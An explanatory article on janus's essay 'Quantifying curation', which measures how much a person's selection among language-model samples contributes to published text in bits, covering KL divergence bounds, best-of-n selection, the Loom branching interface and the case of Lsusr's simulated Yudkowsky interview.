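# Janus's "Quantifying curation": measuring human selection of language-model text in bits

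## Why selected samples mislead about a language model

"Quantifying curation" is an essay from about 2021 by the pseudonymous writer janus, published on janus's own site, generative.ink. It deals with text produced when a language model generates several candidate passages and a person picks the ones to keep. The essay proposes measuring how much the person contributed by picking, using bits, the unit that information theory uses for choices. Without such a figure, a reader who sees only the finished text may credit all of it to the model.

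Curation here means a person's choice of which samples to keep, continue or publish. Unlike rewriting, it adds none of the person's own words, so a curator can shape a whole story without leaving a trace on the page.

### How a base model produces text

Given a passage, a language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A token is a word or piece of a word. To generate a continuation, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the passage, and runs the model again. Repeating this up to some stopping point yields one sample. A base model is trained only to predict the next token; developers make assistants such as ChatGPT by training a base model further.

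The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

P(x₁, …, xₘ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₘ | prompt, x₁, …, xₘ₋₁)

If the first three tokens of a continuation have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, that opening appears in 2 percent of samples, because the probabilities multiply. The product over a hundred tokens is usually tiny, so two 100-token samples from the same prompt rarely match.

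Users can narrow the spread by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, the program draws from the model's probabilities unchanged. At a temperature T below 1, it first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, which favors the more likely tokens. At a temperature of one half, for example, the probabilities of three tokens change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same text.

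Because a language model's answers are sampled at random, it can give different answers to the same factual question. A model that puts 60 percent on "No" and 40 percent on "Yes" will soon give both if asked repeatedly. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) reproduces an exchange in which GPT-3 was asked whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes, and answered first no, then yes. The post explains the change as a way to avoid seeming scripted, but random sampling would be enough to explain it. If one person posts only the first answer and another posts only the second, their readers will get opposite impressions of the same model.

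Assistant models vary less from sample to sample than base models do. In *Generative AI mode collapse*, the essayist Gwern describes models losing so much diversity after training on human preferences that their outputs start to sound the same. Five replies from such a model may be nearly identical, whereas five from a base model can differ in tone, quality and even interpretation of the passage. The person choosing among a base model's replies therefore has more influence on the result.

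### GPT-3 and janus

OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020. It was 116 times larger than GPT-2, which came out the year before. In *GPT-3 Creative Fiction*, Gwern found that the model could learn many tasks from examples or instructions in the prompt, without further training. Gwern and others posted poems, parodies and dialogues they had generated with it, and much of the early argument about what GPT-3 could do relied on such samples.

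Janus was among its most persistent early users, and went on to write "Simulators" (2022), an influential essay on what base models are, and to build Loom, a program for generating and choosing among branching continuations. Some of janus's essays are only on generative.ink. Someone posted *Link to Language models are multiverse generators* on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a strong interest in AI, because several pieces on generative.ink had never appeared on the forum.

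In *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, written for a bound collection of janus's posts, the writer recalls that GPT-3 produced respectable poems and paragraphs "with relatively small amounts of curation." Enthusiasts talked about the model this way at the time, but the phrase doesn't specify how small the amounts were, or relative to what. Gwern was more specific, writing that with a well-adjusted prompt, about one GPT-3 sample in five was good, perhaps even one in three. Gwern compared this with a Markov chain text generator, a much older technique that picks each word from counts of which words followed which in a collection of text. A person might have to generate millions of samples from such a generator to get a few coherent pages.

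### The simulated interview

A LessWrong user called Lsusr posted an interview with a simulated Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who founded the forum. Lsusr wrote the interviewer's lines in OpenAI's playground, a web page for prompting GPT-3, and GPT-3 generated Yudkowsky's replies.

In the discussion of the post, Lsusr said they had written only one side of the conversation, but had often generated several replies and kept the best ones. This upset one reader, who had found the text far more cogent than anything they thought GPT-3 could manage. The reader complained that one of the model's crippling defects, its inability to stay coherent over a long stretch, was "being papered over by human intervention." Another commenter was similarly surprised, having used GPT-3 in a choose-your-own-adventure setting where the model would have the earth blow up in one sentence and a character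 land on it in the next.

Other commenters were less troubled. One wanted this sort of disclosure in such posts but saw some use in not knowing beforehand, and another agreed that the experience had been good practice in detecting nonsense. A third assumed that any GPT-3 text people posted was cherry-picked unless they said otherwise, and guessed that many people on the forum did the same, since picking was the only way to get consistently good replies from the model. This commenter conceded that a sizable number of people did not know this, and was unsure what authors owed them.

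Lsusr then posted five uncurated replies to each of two prompts. These replies show what a curator had to choose from.

The first prompt was the opening greeting. In one reply, the simulated Yudkowsky says "Let's get this over with, then." In another he confirms that he is a simulation of himself, and in a third he says that Lsusr is not the first person to say that, but that it is good to hear. Any of these three could appear in a published interview. In a fourth he says that he is busy but used to it, which confuses the premise, because the real Yudkowsky is the busy one. The fifth starts with "Hey" and digresses into a parenthesis about whether he is the last person to be the real him.

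The second prompt was harder. Lsusr observed that the rationality movement had moved from listing cognitive biases to offering tools for seeking the truth, and approved of the change. One reply was "Yes." Another ignored the remark and announced a plan to survey the current landscape of rationality and ask people what interested them. A third agreed, then complained about the value judgments involved in choosing between cognitive biases, as if people chose their biases. The longest described Bayesian probability theory as a grand unified theory of rationality that was both correct and useless, recommended the speaker's own book, and ended by doubting that anyone had ever changed their mind about anything of substance. The last invented a set of notecards and a project with the writer Julia Galef, but it did respond to Lsusr's point, arguing that a person could want both things at once.

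Readers of the published interview saw one reply at each point and found the whole interview cogent. The uncurated replies suggest that this impression was partly right. GPT-3's response to a greeting needed little selection, since most of the five replies were usable. Its response to an abstract remark needed a good deal more, so a sensible answer there reflected Lsusr's judgment as well as the model's output. The ten replies show that the amount of selection varied from one line of the interview to the next, but they cannot give a reliable rate of good replies, because they are few and Lsusr chose which two prompts to show.

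The reader complained about coherence over length, which is where selection has its largest effect. A base model continues whatever text it is given, so a nonsensical sentence becomes part of the input for every later token. According to janus, nonsense in the prompt harms the output more than brilliance improves it. Uncurated text therefore tends to get worse as it goes on. A curator prevents this decline by removing each bad reply as it appears.

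Suppose an interview has twelve replies, and each is good a third of the time when everything before it is good. Without selection, the model will produce twelve good replies once in 3¹², or 531,441, attempts on average. A curator who resamples each reply until it is good will need an average of three samples per reply, or thirty-six for the whole interview, which is perhaps an hour's work. The finished transcript looks exactly like the one-in-531,441 case, so a reader who does not know about the thirty-six samples has no reason to suspect that the replies were selected.

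### One label for very different amounts of selection

Lsusr's disclosure was a short list that marked "cherry picked" as yes, followed by the sentence about keeping the best of several replies. This was honest, and more than many people offered. But "yes" is too broad, because it could mean picking the better of two samples or the best of a thousand.

Suppose a model writes a passage as good as a given one only once in a thousand samples. A person who draws two samples has a 0.2 percent chance of seeing one that good, and a person who draws a thousand has a 63 percent chance. If the passage is posted as "cherry-picked," the reader cannot tell how many samples the author drew. A passage found after a few samples is some evidence that the model writes this well fairly often, while one found after a thousand is evidence only that it can. The same label would cover a GPT-3 paragraph chosen from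 three samples and Markov chain output chosen from millions, as in Gwern's comparison.

A reader who assumes the worst, as the seasoned LessWrong commenter did, won't mistake selected text for typical text, but still won't know how much selection took place, and will judge an author who picked from two samples as harshly as one who picked from a thousand. An answer of "no" can also mislead, because an author may post the first sample from a prompt after trying and abandoning twenty other prompts.

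Describing the curation in words helps only a little. Janus posted *Language Ex Machina*, an essay generated by OpenAI's model code-davinci-002, with an introduction that gave the initial prompt, little more than a heading. It also explained that the text was produced "with curation on Loom" and with occasional small interventions and edits. Readers learn from this who did what, but not whether janus usually chose from three continuations or from thirty.

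Even the number of samples can be hard to interpret without knowing whether someone chose between whole texts or parts of them. *The Guardian* published an article by GPT-3 on why AI is harmless to human beings. According to Wikipedia, the model was given some ideas and produced eight different essays, which the newspaper merged into one. Eight is far fewer than the thirty-six samples in the imaginary interview, but merging allows an editor to take the best paragraph from each essay, which is a much stronger form of selection than choosing the best whole essay. Similarly, if Lsusr had generated thirty-six complete interviews and looked for one with twelve good replies, the chance of finding it would have been less than one in ten thousand, on the figures above. Choosing each of the twelve replies separately, with the same number of samples per reply, makes success likely.

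Curation can still be worthwhile. In a later essay about illustrations, *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, Gwern recommends a great deal of it, arguing that an image taken from the first sample of a three-word prompt has almost nothing in it of the person who took it. One of Gwern's own published pictures went through five to ten rounds of choosing the best of four, for a total of twenty to forty candidates. Because Gwern reports the rounds, readers know roughly how much credit the selection deserves.

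Readers of janus's work have asked how much selection went into it. One of janus's best-known curated pieces is a GPT-3 imitation of a chapter from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan novel, in which a professor explains how to make magical books that contain endless possible worlds. When another blogger quoted it, one commenter wanted some indication of how many branches janus had considered and how often janus had kept only the first sentence of a longer continuation. Without that information, the commenter could not tell how impressed to be. Another commenter noticed that the text had been selected twice, since janus had chosen the branches and the blogger had then chosen this story to quote.

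Someone in the same discussion pointed out that janus usually does publish a figure, counting two bits for each choice of one paragraph from four, and guessed that the Harry Potter piece was older than the code that counts the bits. A commenter on Lsusr's interview had also wanted a number rather than a yes or no, and had proposed measuring how much the posted text differs from what GPT-3 would generate on its own.

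## How a choice among samples is counted in bits

According to readers, janus's published figures add 2 bits for each paragraph chosen from four. The rule depends only on the number of branches, which are alternative samples that continue the same passage. The rest of what is needed to interpret the figures is standard information theory, which applies to anyone who chooses among random samples.

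### Adding up the picks

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so choosing one of n branches counts as log2(n) bits. Choosing from two branches counts as 1 bit, from four as 2, from five as about 2.3, and from eight as 3. Someone who generates only one branch and keeps it has made no choice, which counts as log2(1) = 0 bits.

Logarithms allow the picks to add up. A writer who picks from four paragraphs, and then from four continuations of the chosen one, could arrive at any of sixteen texts. Ten such picks lead to 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible texts, and the base-two logarithm of that number is 20, which is ten times 2. The picks need not be the same size. For k picks, the total is

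B = log2(n₁) + log2(n₂) + … + log2(nₖ)

Picking from three branches, then five, then four gives about 5.9 bits, the same as one pick from sixty.

Dividing the total by the number of tokens makes long and short texts comparable. If the ten paragraphs have 100 tokens each, 20 bits is 0.02 bits per token. A writer who picked from four continuations every ten tokens would make 100 picks over the same length, which is 200 bits, or 0.2 per token. Even 200 bits is a small share of the information that determines the wording. If the model's uncertainty at each token is like a choice among eight equally likely options, random sampling contributes about 3,000 bits over the thousand tokens.

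The same amount of generated text can allow very different numbers of bits of selection. Suppose a program generates 40 chunks. If they form four complete texts of ten chunks each, a writer who picks one text makes a 2-bit choice. If the program instead generates four chunks at a time and continues from the one a second writer picks, that writer makes ten 2-bit choices, for a total of 20 bits. Both writers discard thirty chunks, but the second discards each one before the model continues from it. To make a 20-bit choice among complete texts, the first writer would need more than ten million chunks. However, only the first writer can judge how each text ends before choosing.

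Cutting a continuation short is also a choice. If a sample could reasonably stop after any of its five sentences, choosing where to stop adds at most about 2.3 bits. The reader who asked how often janus kept only the first sentence of a continuation was asking about this kind of selection.

### Text typed in by hand

When a writer types a phrase into the story instead of picking it from branches, there is no n to count. The usual substitute is surprisal, minus log2 of the probability the model gives the phrase at that point. The earlier three-token opening, which appears in 2 percent of samples, has a surprisal of 5.6 bits. This is on the same scale as picking, because a writer who didn't type the opening would have to generate about fifty samples, on average, to see it once, and log2(50) is also 5.6.

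Typing usually adds many bits to the total. A fifteen-token sentence that averages 4 bits per token adds 60 bits, as many as thirty choices among four samples. Correcting a typo may add almost nothing, because the model already gave the right token a high probability. A token with a probability of 90 percent adds only 0.15 bits. A total that omits typed text can therefore miss most of what a person contributed. The reader who explained janus's rule of 2 bits per pick was not sure whether the total published with one story included inserted text.

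The number of bits also depends on the model and its settings. Training a base model lowers its average surprisal on human writing, so typing an ordinary sentence will usually count as fewer bits with a better model. Lowering the temperature raises the count for unlikely words. In the earlier example of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, typing the least likely one counts as 2.3 bits at temperature 1 and 3.2 bits at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero, typing anything but the most likely token counts as infinitely many bits.

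### The count as an upper limit

Let P(x) be the probability that a single sample from the model is the text x, and Q(x) the probability that x is the text a reader sees after someone has picked from n samples. The reader can see x only if x is among the samples. Each sample has a chance P(x) of being x, so the chance that at least one of them is x cannot exceed n times P(x). Therefore

Q(x) ≤ n × P(x)

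This holds no matter how shrewdly the person chooses. The factors multiply over several choices, so B bits of selection can make a text at most 2^B times as likely as it would be without selection.

The same limit applies to whole classes of text. If one sample in a thousand is a passable sonnet, 2 bits of selection can raise that rate to at most four in a thousand. With 10 bits the limit is above 100 percent, so it no longer restricts the result.

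KL divergence turns this comparison into an average over all the texts a curator might publish:

D(Q‖P) = the sum over x of Q(x) × log2(Q(x) / P(x))

*Explanations for KL divergence* (2026), which follows a 2022 post by Callum McDougall, begins with expected surprise. If one reader expects raw model output and another knows exactly how the curator picks, the KL divergence is the average number of extra bits of surprise the first reader feels at the curated texts. Since curation makes no text more than 2^B times as likely, this average cannot exceed B.

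The same page warns that KL divergence can confuse newcomers because it is not symmetric and can grow without limit as probabilities approach zero. Unlimited growth is possible when a person types text, since the model may give that text almost no probability, but not when a curator picks among samples, since the model has already produced them.

The limit holds only if the number of samples is fixed before anyone reads them. But many people keep sampling until they like something. Lsusr did roughly this for the simulated interview, sometimes taking the first answer and rarely generating more than ten. Suppose a third of replies are good and the curator stops at the first good one. Good replies become three times as likely as they would be without curation, for a KL divergence of log2(3), or 1.58 bits. Taking the logarithm of the number of samples actually drawn gives only about 1.2 bits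 on average, and zero whenever the first sample is good. The success rate is therefore a better basis for the figure here. For the imaginary interview with twelve replies, it gives 19 bits, which matches the one chance in 531,441 of getting twelve good replies without curation.

Abandoned branches raise a similar practical problem for users of Loom. One reader of *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, the blog post that quoted janus's Harry Potter imitation, objected that janus's total leaves out any selection within branches that the writer later drops. Suppose a writer gets a decent result with 4 bits of selection, looks through hundreds of other sentences for something better, finds nothing, and shares the first result. The reader thought it clearly wrong to report only 4 bits, but granted that the figure reflected something true, since GPT-3 would have produced this text without the further search.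 Another reader replied that the bits do describe the process, because the count for each pick includes the alternatives.

Whether reading every finished text before choosing adds to the bit count depends on the shape of the tree. Suppose a writer explores every branch of a tree with four options at each of two steps. This produces sixteen finished texts, and the path to any one of them counts as log2(16), or 4 bits. Reading all sixteen before deciding adds nothing to the total. But if the writer extends some of the abandoned branches much further, there may be 300 finished candidates. The limit is then log2(300), or about 8.2 bits, even if the text the writer shares is only two picks from the start.

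### How far picking moves the text

The bit count is an upper bound on the effect of selection, and the actual effect is usually smaller. In the standard case, best-of-n, a person or program ranks n samples and keeps the highest-ranked one.

Suppose that no two texts tie, and give each possible text a score u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's output that ranks below it. A single random sample is equally likely to have any score. The highest of n samples tends to have a high one, and the probability of a text with score u changes by a factor of n × uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the texts that win gives

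D(Q‖P) = log2(n) − (n − 1) / (n ln 2)

where ln 2 is about 0.693.

| Samples | Bits counted | KL divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 2.02 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 5.22 |

Picking the best of four therefore shifts the distribution of text by less than half of the 2 bits counted. Only texts at the very top of the ranking become four times as likely. A text in the middle becomes half as likely as before, and one at the bottom is almost never picked. As n grows, the difference between the bits counted and the KL divergence approaches 1.44 bits. This matters little for one pick from a thousand, but it adds up over many small picks. Ten rounds of best-of-four count as 20 bits but have a KL divergence of 9.2 bits.

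That is still far more than a single pick from four complete texts can achieve. If each chunk has an even chance of being good, regardless of what came before it, one ten-chunk text in 1,024 will be good throughout. A writer choosing among four complete texts then has a 0.4 percent chance of finding such a text, while a writer who chooses among four options for each chunk, and picks a good one whenever there is one, has a 52 percent chance of producing one.

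Ties reduce the effect further. When a third of replies are good and a curator sorts them only into good and bad, then picks at random from the better group available, the KL divergence with four samples is 0.67 bits. A curator who cannot tell the replies apart picks at random from all four, so the published texts have the same probabilities as unselected ones. The KL divergence is then zero, but the count is still 2 bits per pick.

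Duplicate branches inflate the count in the same way. At temperature zero, all four branches are identical, so the writer has nothing to choose between, but log2(4) is still 2. A simple correction uses the probability that a random pick would give the same text. If the chosen text appears c times among n branches, that probability is c/n, and the choice counts as log2(n/c) bits. When three of four branches are identical, choosing their text counts as 0.4 bits and choosing the other branch counts as 2. Exact copies are easy to detect, but it is harder to detect paragraphs that take the story in the same direction in different words, and a program that compares only the wording will treat them as separate options.

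Gwern estimates that choosing the picture over several rounds of best-of-four took under 20 bits, and that everything together, including the prompt, the editing and the service's personalization to Gwern's taste, took under 65. Gwern treats these numbers as upper bounds because the choices were probably quite predictable. Almost anyone would reject a picture with badly mangled hands, so rejecting it reveals little about the person choosing. Gwern is estimating how much information came from the user, not how far the result departs from the model's usual output. A curator who rejects every picture with mangled hands contributes almost no personal information but still changes which pictures readers see.

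### Halving the possibilities

The commenter on Lsusr's interview who wanted a number proposed KL divergence as the proper measure of how impressive GPT-3's outputs are, and had earlier suggested it to an unnamed GPT-3 blogger. The commenter also gave a way to estimate it. At each step, the person selecting the text divides everything the model might generate into two halves of equal probability. They can then choose a half, which counts as 1 bit, or flip a coin to decide, which counts as 0 bits.

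Picking a half doubles the probability of every text in it and rules out the rest, so the KL divergence is 1 bit. Choosing the half by coin flip leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the divergence is 0. If three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first token is one half and the other two together are the other half. Someone who wants anything but the first token applies 1 bit of selection, and the model then picks between the remaining two at random, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

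This protocol records 0 bits for a curator with no preference, whereas log2(n) would record 2 bits for a random pick from four. Each bit the protocol records also corresponds to a full bit of change in the output. Restricting the model to a chosen quarter of its possible texts counts as 2 bits and shifts the output by 2 bits, while taking the best of four random samples, which log2(n) also counts as 2 bits, shifts it by only 0.92.

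Nobody can divide the set of all paragraphs a model might write in half, as they easily could with a list of tokens. For paragraphs, the commenter suggested adding 2 bits to the total each time the writer generates three, then letting the writer pick one or go back to the previous position. Going back is a fourth option, so the choice counts as log2(4) bits. The writer adds these bits before reading the paragraphs, so a failed search still counts. That would answer the objection about abandoned branches, since a hundred dead ends would add 200 bits. For someone who backtracks often, the total could be far above the real KL divergence.

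### Yudkowsky's optimization power

Measuring a choice in bits was a familiar idea on LessWrong well before GPT-3. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, a 2008 post, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure of how successfully a process steers the world toward what it prefers. Given a ranking of the possible outcomes, the measure is minus log2 of the share that are at least as good as the one achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post comparing several such proposals, gives the example of achieving the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the result is 2 bits.

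The number of bits depends on what one counts as the possible outcomes. Yudkowsky's illustration was a book whose letters are shuffled at random. Even a trillion shuffles would come nowhere near producing a play as good as Shakespeare's. Any coherent paragraph scores hundreds of bits when compared with random letters, but the comparison that matters for curation is with GPT-3's own output. By that measure, an ordinary paragraph scores about 1 bit, since about half of the samples are at least as good.

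Yudkowsky's measure also differs from janus's count in that it depends only on the result. A paragraph in the top thousandth of the model's output scores about 10 bits whether the writer found it on the first attempt or the ten-thousandth. An early commenter on the 2008 post complained that the formula doesn't include the number of trials. Janus's count is calculated from the number of alternatives, so it gives the same total whether the writer picked the best branch each time or the worst.

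Luck therefore affects the two measures differently. If no texts tie, even a single unselected sample scores an average of 1.44 bits by Yudkowsky's measure, and the best of four scores an average of 3.0. For the same best-of-four choice, janus's rule gives 2 bits and the KL divergence is 0.92 bits. All three numbers are correct, but they measure different quantities, so a figure in bits is hard to interpret unless its author specifies which one it measures.

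Yudkowsky also warned against equating such a figure with how impressive something seems to people. People give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee could never find them. They also judge repeated successes by the effort behind the method. To its programmers, the chess computer Deep Blue was a single achievement, although it had to search for good moves anew in every game. KL divergence measures how far the published texts depart from the model's usual ones. The LessWrong commenter hoped it would measure how impressive GPT-3's outputs were, but for that a reader also has to judge how good the usual ones are.

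## Selection in practice: Loom and the simulator view

To count bits of selection, a writer needs to know how many branches were available at each choice. An ordinary document keeps only the chosen text. Loom, janus's program for writing with base models, stores both the chosen and rejected branches in a tree.

### From retries to a tree

In an appendix to *Cyborgism*, an essay proposing that AI safety researchers steer base models by hand instead of delegating work to autonomous agents, janus describes how Loom came about. In the summer of 2020, janus was using GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that was then the only public way to reach the model. Its retry button took about fifteen seconds to produce another continuation. Janus found that a few retries usually produced something far better than the first attempt, and that several continuations of one passage were often worth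 pursuing. The game couldn't store them side by side, so janus copied them into linked documents, and later into a diagram. Janus then made a web page that ran many copies of the game at once and displayed up to a dozen continuations together. Janus built Loom after getting direct access to GPT-3.

A session in Loom starts with a passage, which forms the root of a tree. The writer asks for N continuations, and the program adds each one as a child of that passage. The writer then picks a child, edits it if necessary, and generates children of that one. The writer can also go back to an earlier point and start in another direction without losing the existing branches. The developer, socketteer, lists two ways to view the tree in the program's public code repository, *loom*. Read mode shows a single line of the story as continuous text, and the tree view shows the branches, which the writer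 can expand, collapse or rearrange.

Janus generates fewer than five continuations at a time on average, but sometimes more than a hundred, and stops when one is good enough. Janus usually chooses again within a paragraph. Janus's largest tree has about 10,000 pages and its longest branch has about 300, so reading only that branch would show someone about 3 percent of the text.

A tree like this makes the bits easy to add up. The total for a finished text is the sum of log2 of the number of children at each choice on the path from the root to the text's last passage. The same rule covers retries. If a writer rejects four continuations, generates four more and keeps one of those, that point has eight children and adds 3 bits. Loom saves each tree as a JSON file, so a short script could do the sum.

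Later changes to the tree can make the count wrong. If a writer deletes three rejected branches, the remaining one appears to have had no alternatives and counts as 0 bits. If the writer finishes a story and then generates twelve more versions of its opening, the story's count goes up, although nobody chose it over those twelve. A reliable count therefore requires a record of each choice from when the writer made it, and readers need access to that record to check the count. According to *loom*, the program's documentation, the alpha release saved data only locally, so checking depended on the writer publishing the tree.

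### The multiverse picture

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, describe a writing interface for GPT-3 with similar reading and tree views. It is based on what they call a multiverse, the branching structure that results when a writer keeps every continuation of a passage and continues each one in turn. The term comes from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in its own branch. A writer's tree, however, contains only the few continuations that someone generated, so the bits measure a choice among those few.

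Reynolds and McDonell distinguish two ways in which a story can be open. Future events may be undecided, such as whether the hero escapes, and so may facts about the present situation, such as whether a mysterious mentor is good or evil. Choosing a branch can settle either. If half of the continuations reveal that the mentor is evil, picking one of them takes 1 bit, and the model then continues a story with an evil mentor without further selection.

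"Quantifying curation" also discusses where a tree should branch. Splitting after every fixed number of tokens is wasteful, because at some points the model gives a single token a probability above 99 percent and any alternative would be incoherent. One solution is to draw different tokens until their probabilities add up to a set threshold, so that the tree splits mainly where the probability is spread over several tokens.

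The usual count is an upper limit only when the branches are independent samples. It can be too low when the program instead offers the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold. For example, if three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the threshold is 90 percent, the program offers all three because no two reach the threshold. Picking the least likely one counts as log2(3), or 1.6 bits, but it raises that token's probability from 0.2 to 1, a change of 2.3 bits. The same problem arises with Loom's hotkeys for replacing a selected token with an alternative. In both cases, the token's surprisal is the better figure.

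### Counts attached to stories

A reader of *Janus' GPT Wrangling* linked to a story on generative.ink as an example of janus's published counts, and suspected that the total leaves out inserted text. If so, the omission could be large, even though janus often adds only half a sentence or a single word. At the earlier rate of 4 bits per token, a seven-token fragment adds 28 bits.

Another reader could not tell how impressed to be by janus's Harry Potter imitation, and wanted something like the correction that careful scientists make for multiple comparisons. A researcher who tests twenty false hypotheses at the usual 5 percent threshold has a 64 percent chance of at least one "significant" result by luck. The simplest correction multiplies each p-value by twenty. The limit on curation uses the same reasoning, because drawing n samples makes a given kind of text at most n times as likely to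 appear. A reader who sees a count of 10 bits can ask whether the passage would still be impressive if the model produced something like it only once in 1,024 attempts.

That correction is only as accurate as the list of choices it is based on. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, called the Harry Potter passage the product of a "rigged demo" because janus had used Loom for a long time and picked a favorite, and Alexander had then quoted the best parts. Neither choice appears on the path through the story's tree. If janus chose from 64 stories and Alexander from 16 passages, those two choices would add up to 10 bits.

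### What a curator chooses in a simulator

Janus views a base model as a simulator, which *Cyborgism* defines as a system that predicts how some state will develop, draws one outcome from the prediction, and repeats from the new state. For GPT-3, the state is the text so far. This process produces characters and narrators, and the model can write a bishop as readily as an atheist because it is not tied to either.

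*Janus' GPT Wrangling* gives an example in which GPT-3 is writing a Victorian story and mistakenly has a character take out a cell phone. Because the phone is now part of the text, the model must continue a story in which a Victorian has one. Such a story may well be about a dream or a simulation, and the characters may start to discuss whether their world is real. If the phone appears in one of four branches, choosing among them takes 2 bits of selection, and that single choice can determine whether the story remains a period drama or becomes one about characters who discover that they are fictional.

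Selection therefore specifies which of the possible stories the model goes on to write. Janus reports being able to control any feature of a text this way, but only so many at once, because each added feature makes a suitable branch less likely. If half of all continuations have a feature the writer wants, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one of four branches has it. The chance of finding a branch with two such features, if they are independent, is 68 percent, and with three it is 41 percent. The writer must then draw more samples, give up a feature, or spread the features over several paragraphs.

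One of janus's early stories combined control and chance. A character interrupted a fight scene to explain a "Loom of Time" that wove possible futures together. Janus started a new branch and got another character to ask about it. Loom did not exist yet, but one of the resulting branches contained an operating manual for a branching interface. Janus had planned for the story to reveal something about the problem janus was working on, but had not planned the manual. At the time, janus was spending hours a day sorting branching stories and looking for a better way to store them. A curator in that position would tend to keep passages about branching, so the manual's subject is less surprising than its form.

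*Cyborgism* goes further and describes the person as the only one steering, because a simulator has no preferences about where the text goes. That is fair if steering means having a purpose, but misleading if it means determining what the text contains. Random sampling contributes far more information than the curator, about 3,000 bits compared with 20 in the earlier example of ten paragraphs.

### Who wrote *Language Ex Machina*?

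In *Language Ex Machina*, janus claims to have done much more than steer the model. The essay, which grew from the heading "Natural Language as Executable Code," describes a language model as a ghostly imitation of the world that people have written about. It grows stranger and eventually breaks up into fragments of dialogue and unfinished notes. On LessWrong, janus said the content was very much janus's own, though janus had written almost none of the words. Janus said most of the ideas were janus's, or too similar to be an accident, and that janus had never stated them to the model.

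Suppose the essay took fifty choices among five branches, for a total of 116 bits. Gwern estimates that the text of an image prompt carries at most half a bit per character, because such prompts are so predictable. At that rate, 116 bits correspond to about 230 characters of typed instructions, or two or three sentences. The equivalent in ordinary prose would be shorter, because ordinary prose is less predictable. It would be shorter still if measured by the KL divergence, which is about half the bit count when choosing the best of five. Two sentences are enough space to tell a writer what to discuss and which side to take, but they leave nearly all of the wording open. On these assumptions, janus's claim is plausible for the essay's themes and much weaker for its sentences.

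Some of the ideas also came from the model. Janus said the most novel was a comparison between sampling text and quantum measurement, in which each random outcome adds detail that the underlying laws leave open. Janus had already thought of GPT's sampling this way, but had not applied the idea to physics. Editors also recognize and keep good ideas, usually without claiming to have had them.

Another objection is that the meaning comes from the readers. Janus had argued in the same discussion that the essay could not be nonsense because several intelligent people found it profound. One commenter answered that intelligent people have believed and done many crazy things, pointed to the essay's invented links and a fake quotation from the physicist Richard Feynman, and compared the text to a Rorschach blot. Popularity is weak evidence here, since vague writing can suggest different profound ideas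 to different people. The objection also applies to janus as a reader. A curator who already has an idea in mind may see it in an ambiguous paragraph and choose that paragraph, and the choice would still count as 2 bits even if nobody else would find the idea there.

Gwern suggests an experiment for images that could be adapted to settle this. People would see versions from different stages of the selection process and try to identify the final one. For an essay, readers who know janus's other work could compare the chosen paragraphs with the rejected ones. If they could usually identify janus's choices, the selection would have put something recognizable into the text.

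A high count also doesn't guarantee that the curator feels like an author. Reynolds and McDonell tested their interface with five users and found that design flaws could easily damage the sense of owning the result. When generating text was easy and changing it was hard, people became passive and relied almost entirely on the model's output. A passive user still adds 2 bits with every pick from four. The count doesn't measure effort either. Gwern's alchemical picture for a website's error page contained perhaps six times as much information as a careless blog illustration, but took closer to a hundred times the work.

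### When the branches are too similar

Janus works almost exclusively with base models, partly because this kind of steering depends on variety. *Janus' GPT Wrangling* gives an early example, from 2022, of how assistant training can reduce that variety. When prompted for a random number, an older version of GPT-3 produced varied answers. InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained on human feedback, nearly always produced 63 with the same prompt and temperature. It assigned 63 a probability of 36 percent, so even at temperature 1, at least two of four samples would be 63 about 45 percent of the time. If the numbers were spread evenly from 1 to 100, the chance of any match among four samples would be 6 percent.

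Researchers were still working on mode collapse in 2025. Gwern's *'AI mode collapse' directory* lists *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper from that year by Zhang and colleagues on mitigating it and restoring diversity.

A writer can also ask an assistant for five different openings in one reply. These are real alternatives but not independent samples, because the model generates each opening based partly on the previous ones. Choosing the fifth counts as 2.3 bits, even if the assistant would almost never have written it when asked for a single opening. In that case, the request made the opening much more likely, but a count of picks leaves out the prompt's contribution. Gwern estimates that an eight-word prompt can carry up to 20 bits, as many as ten picks from four.

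## What the measure says about a model's capability

Suppose a curator needs many rounds of picking to get a sound paragraph from one model and hardly any to get one from another. Most people would call the second model better at writing paragraphs. Janus's count supplies a unit for this comparison, and the rest of the argument is ordinary probability:

1. Choose a standard that each sample either meets or fails, such as "a paragraph with no factual errors."
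2. With a given prompt and settings, a model meets the standard in some share p of its samples.
3. Keeping only those samples makes them 1/p times as likely, which takes log2(1/p) bits of selection.
4. A model that needs fewer bits therefore meets the standard more often on its own, and is more capable by that standard.

The arithmetic is sound. The difficulties come from the prompt, and from whoever decides that a sample meets the standard.

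### Bits needed to reach a standard

A model that succeeds once in 100 samples needs log2(100), or about 6.6, bits of curation from a perfect judge. A model that succeeds once in four needs 2 bits. Each doubling of the success rate reduces the curation needed by 1 bit, so the difference of about 4.6 bits means the second model succeeds 25 times as often.

This scale is more useful for comparing low success rates than high ones. Raising a success rate from 90 to 99 percent reduces the measure by only 0.14 bits, even though failures become ten times rarer. For a model that answers medical questions, the failure rate is more useful.

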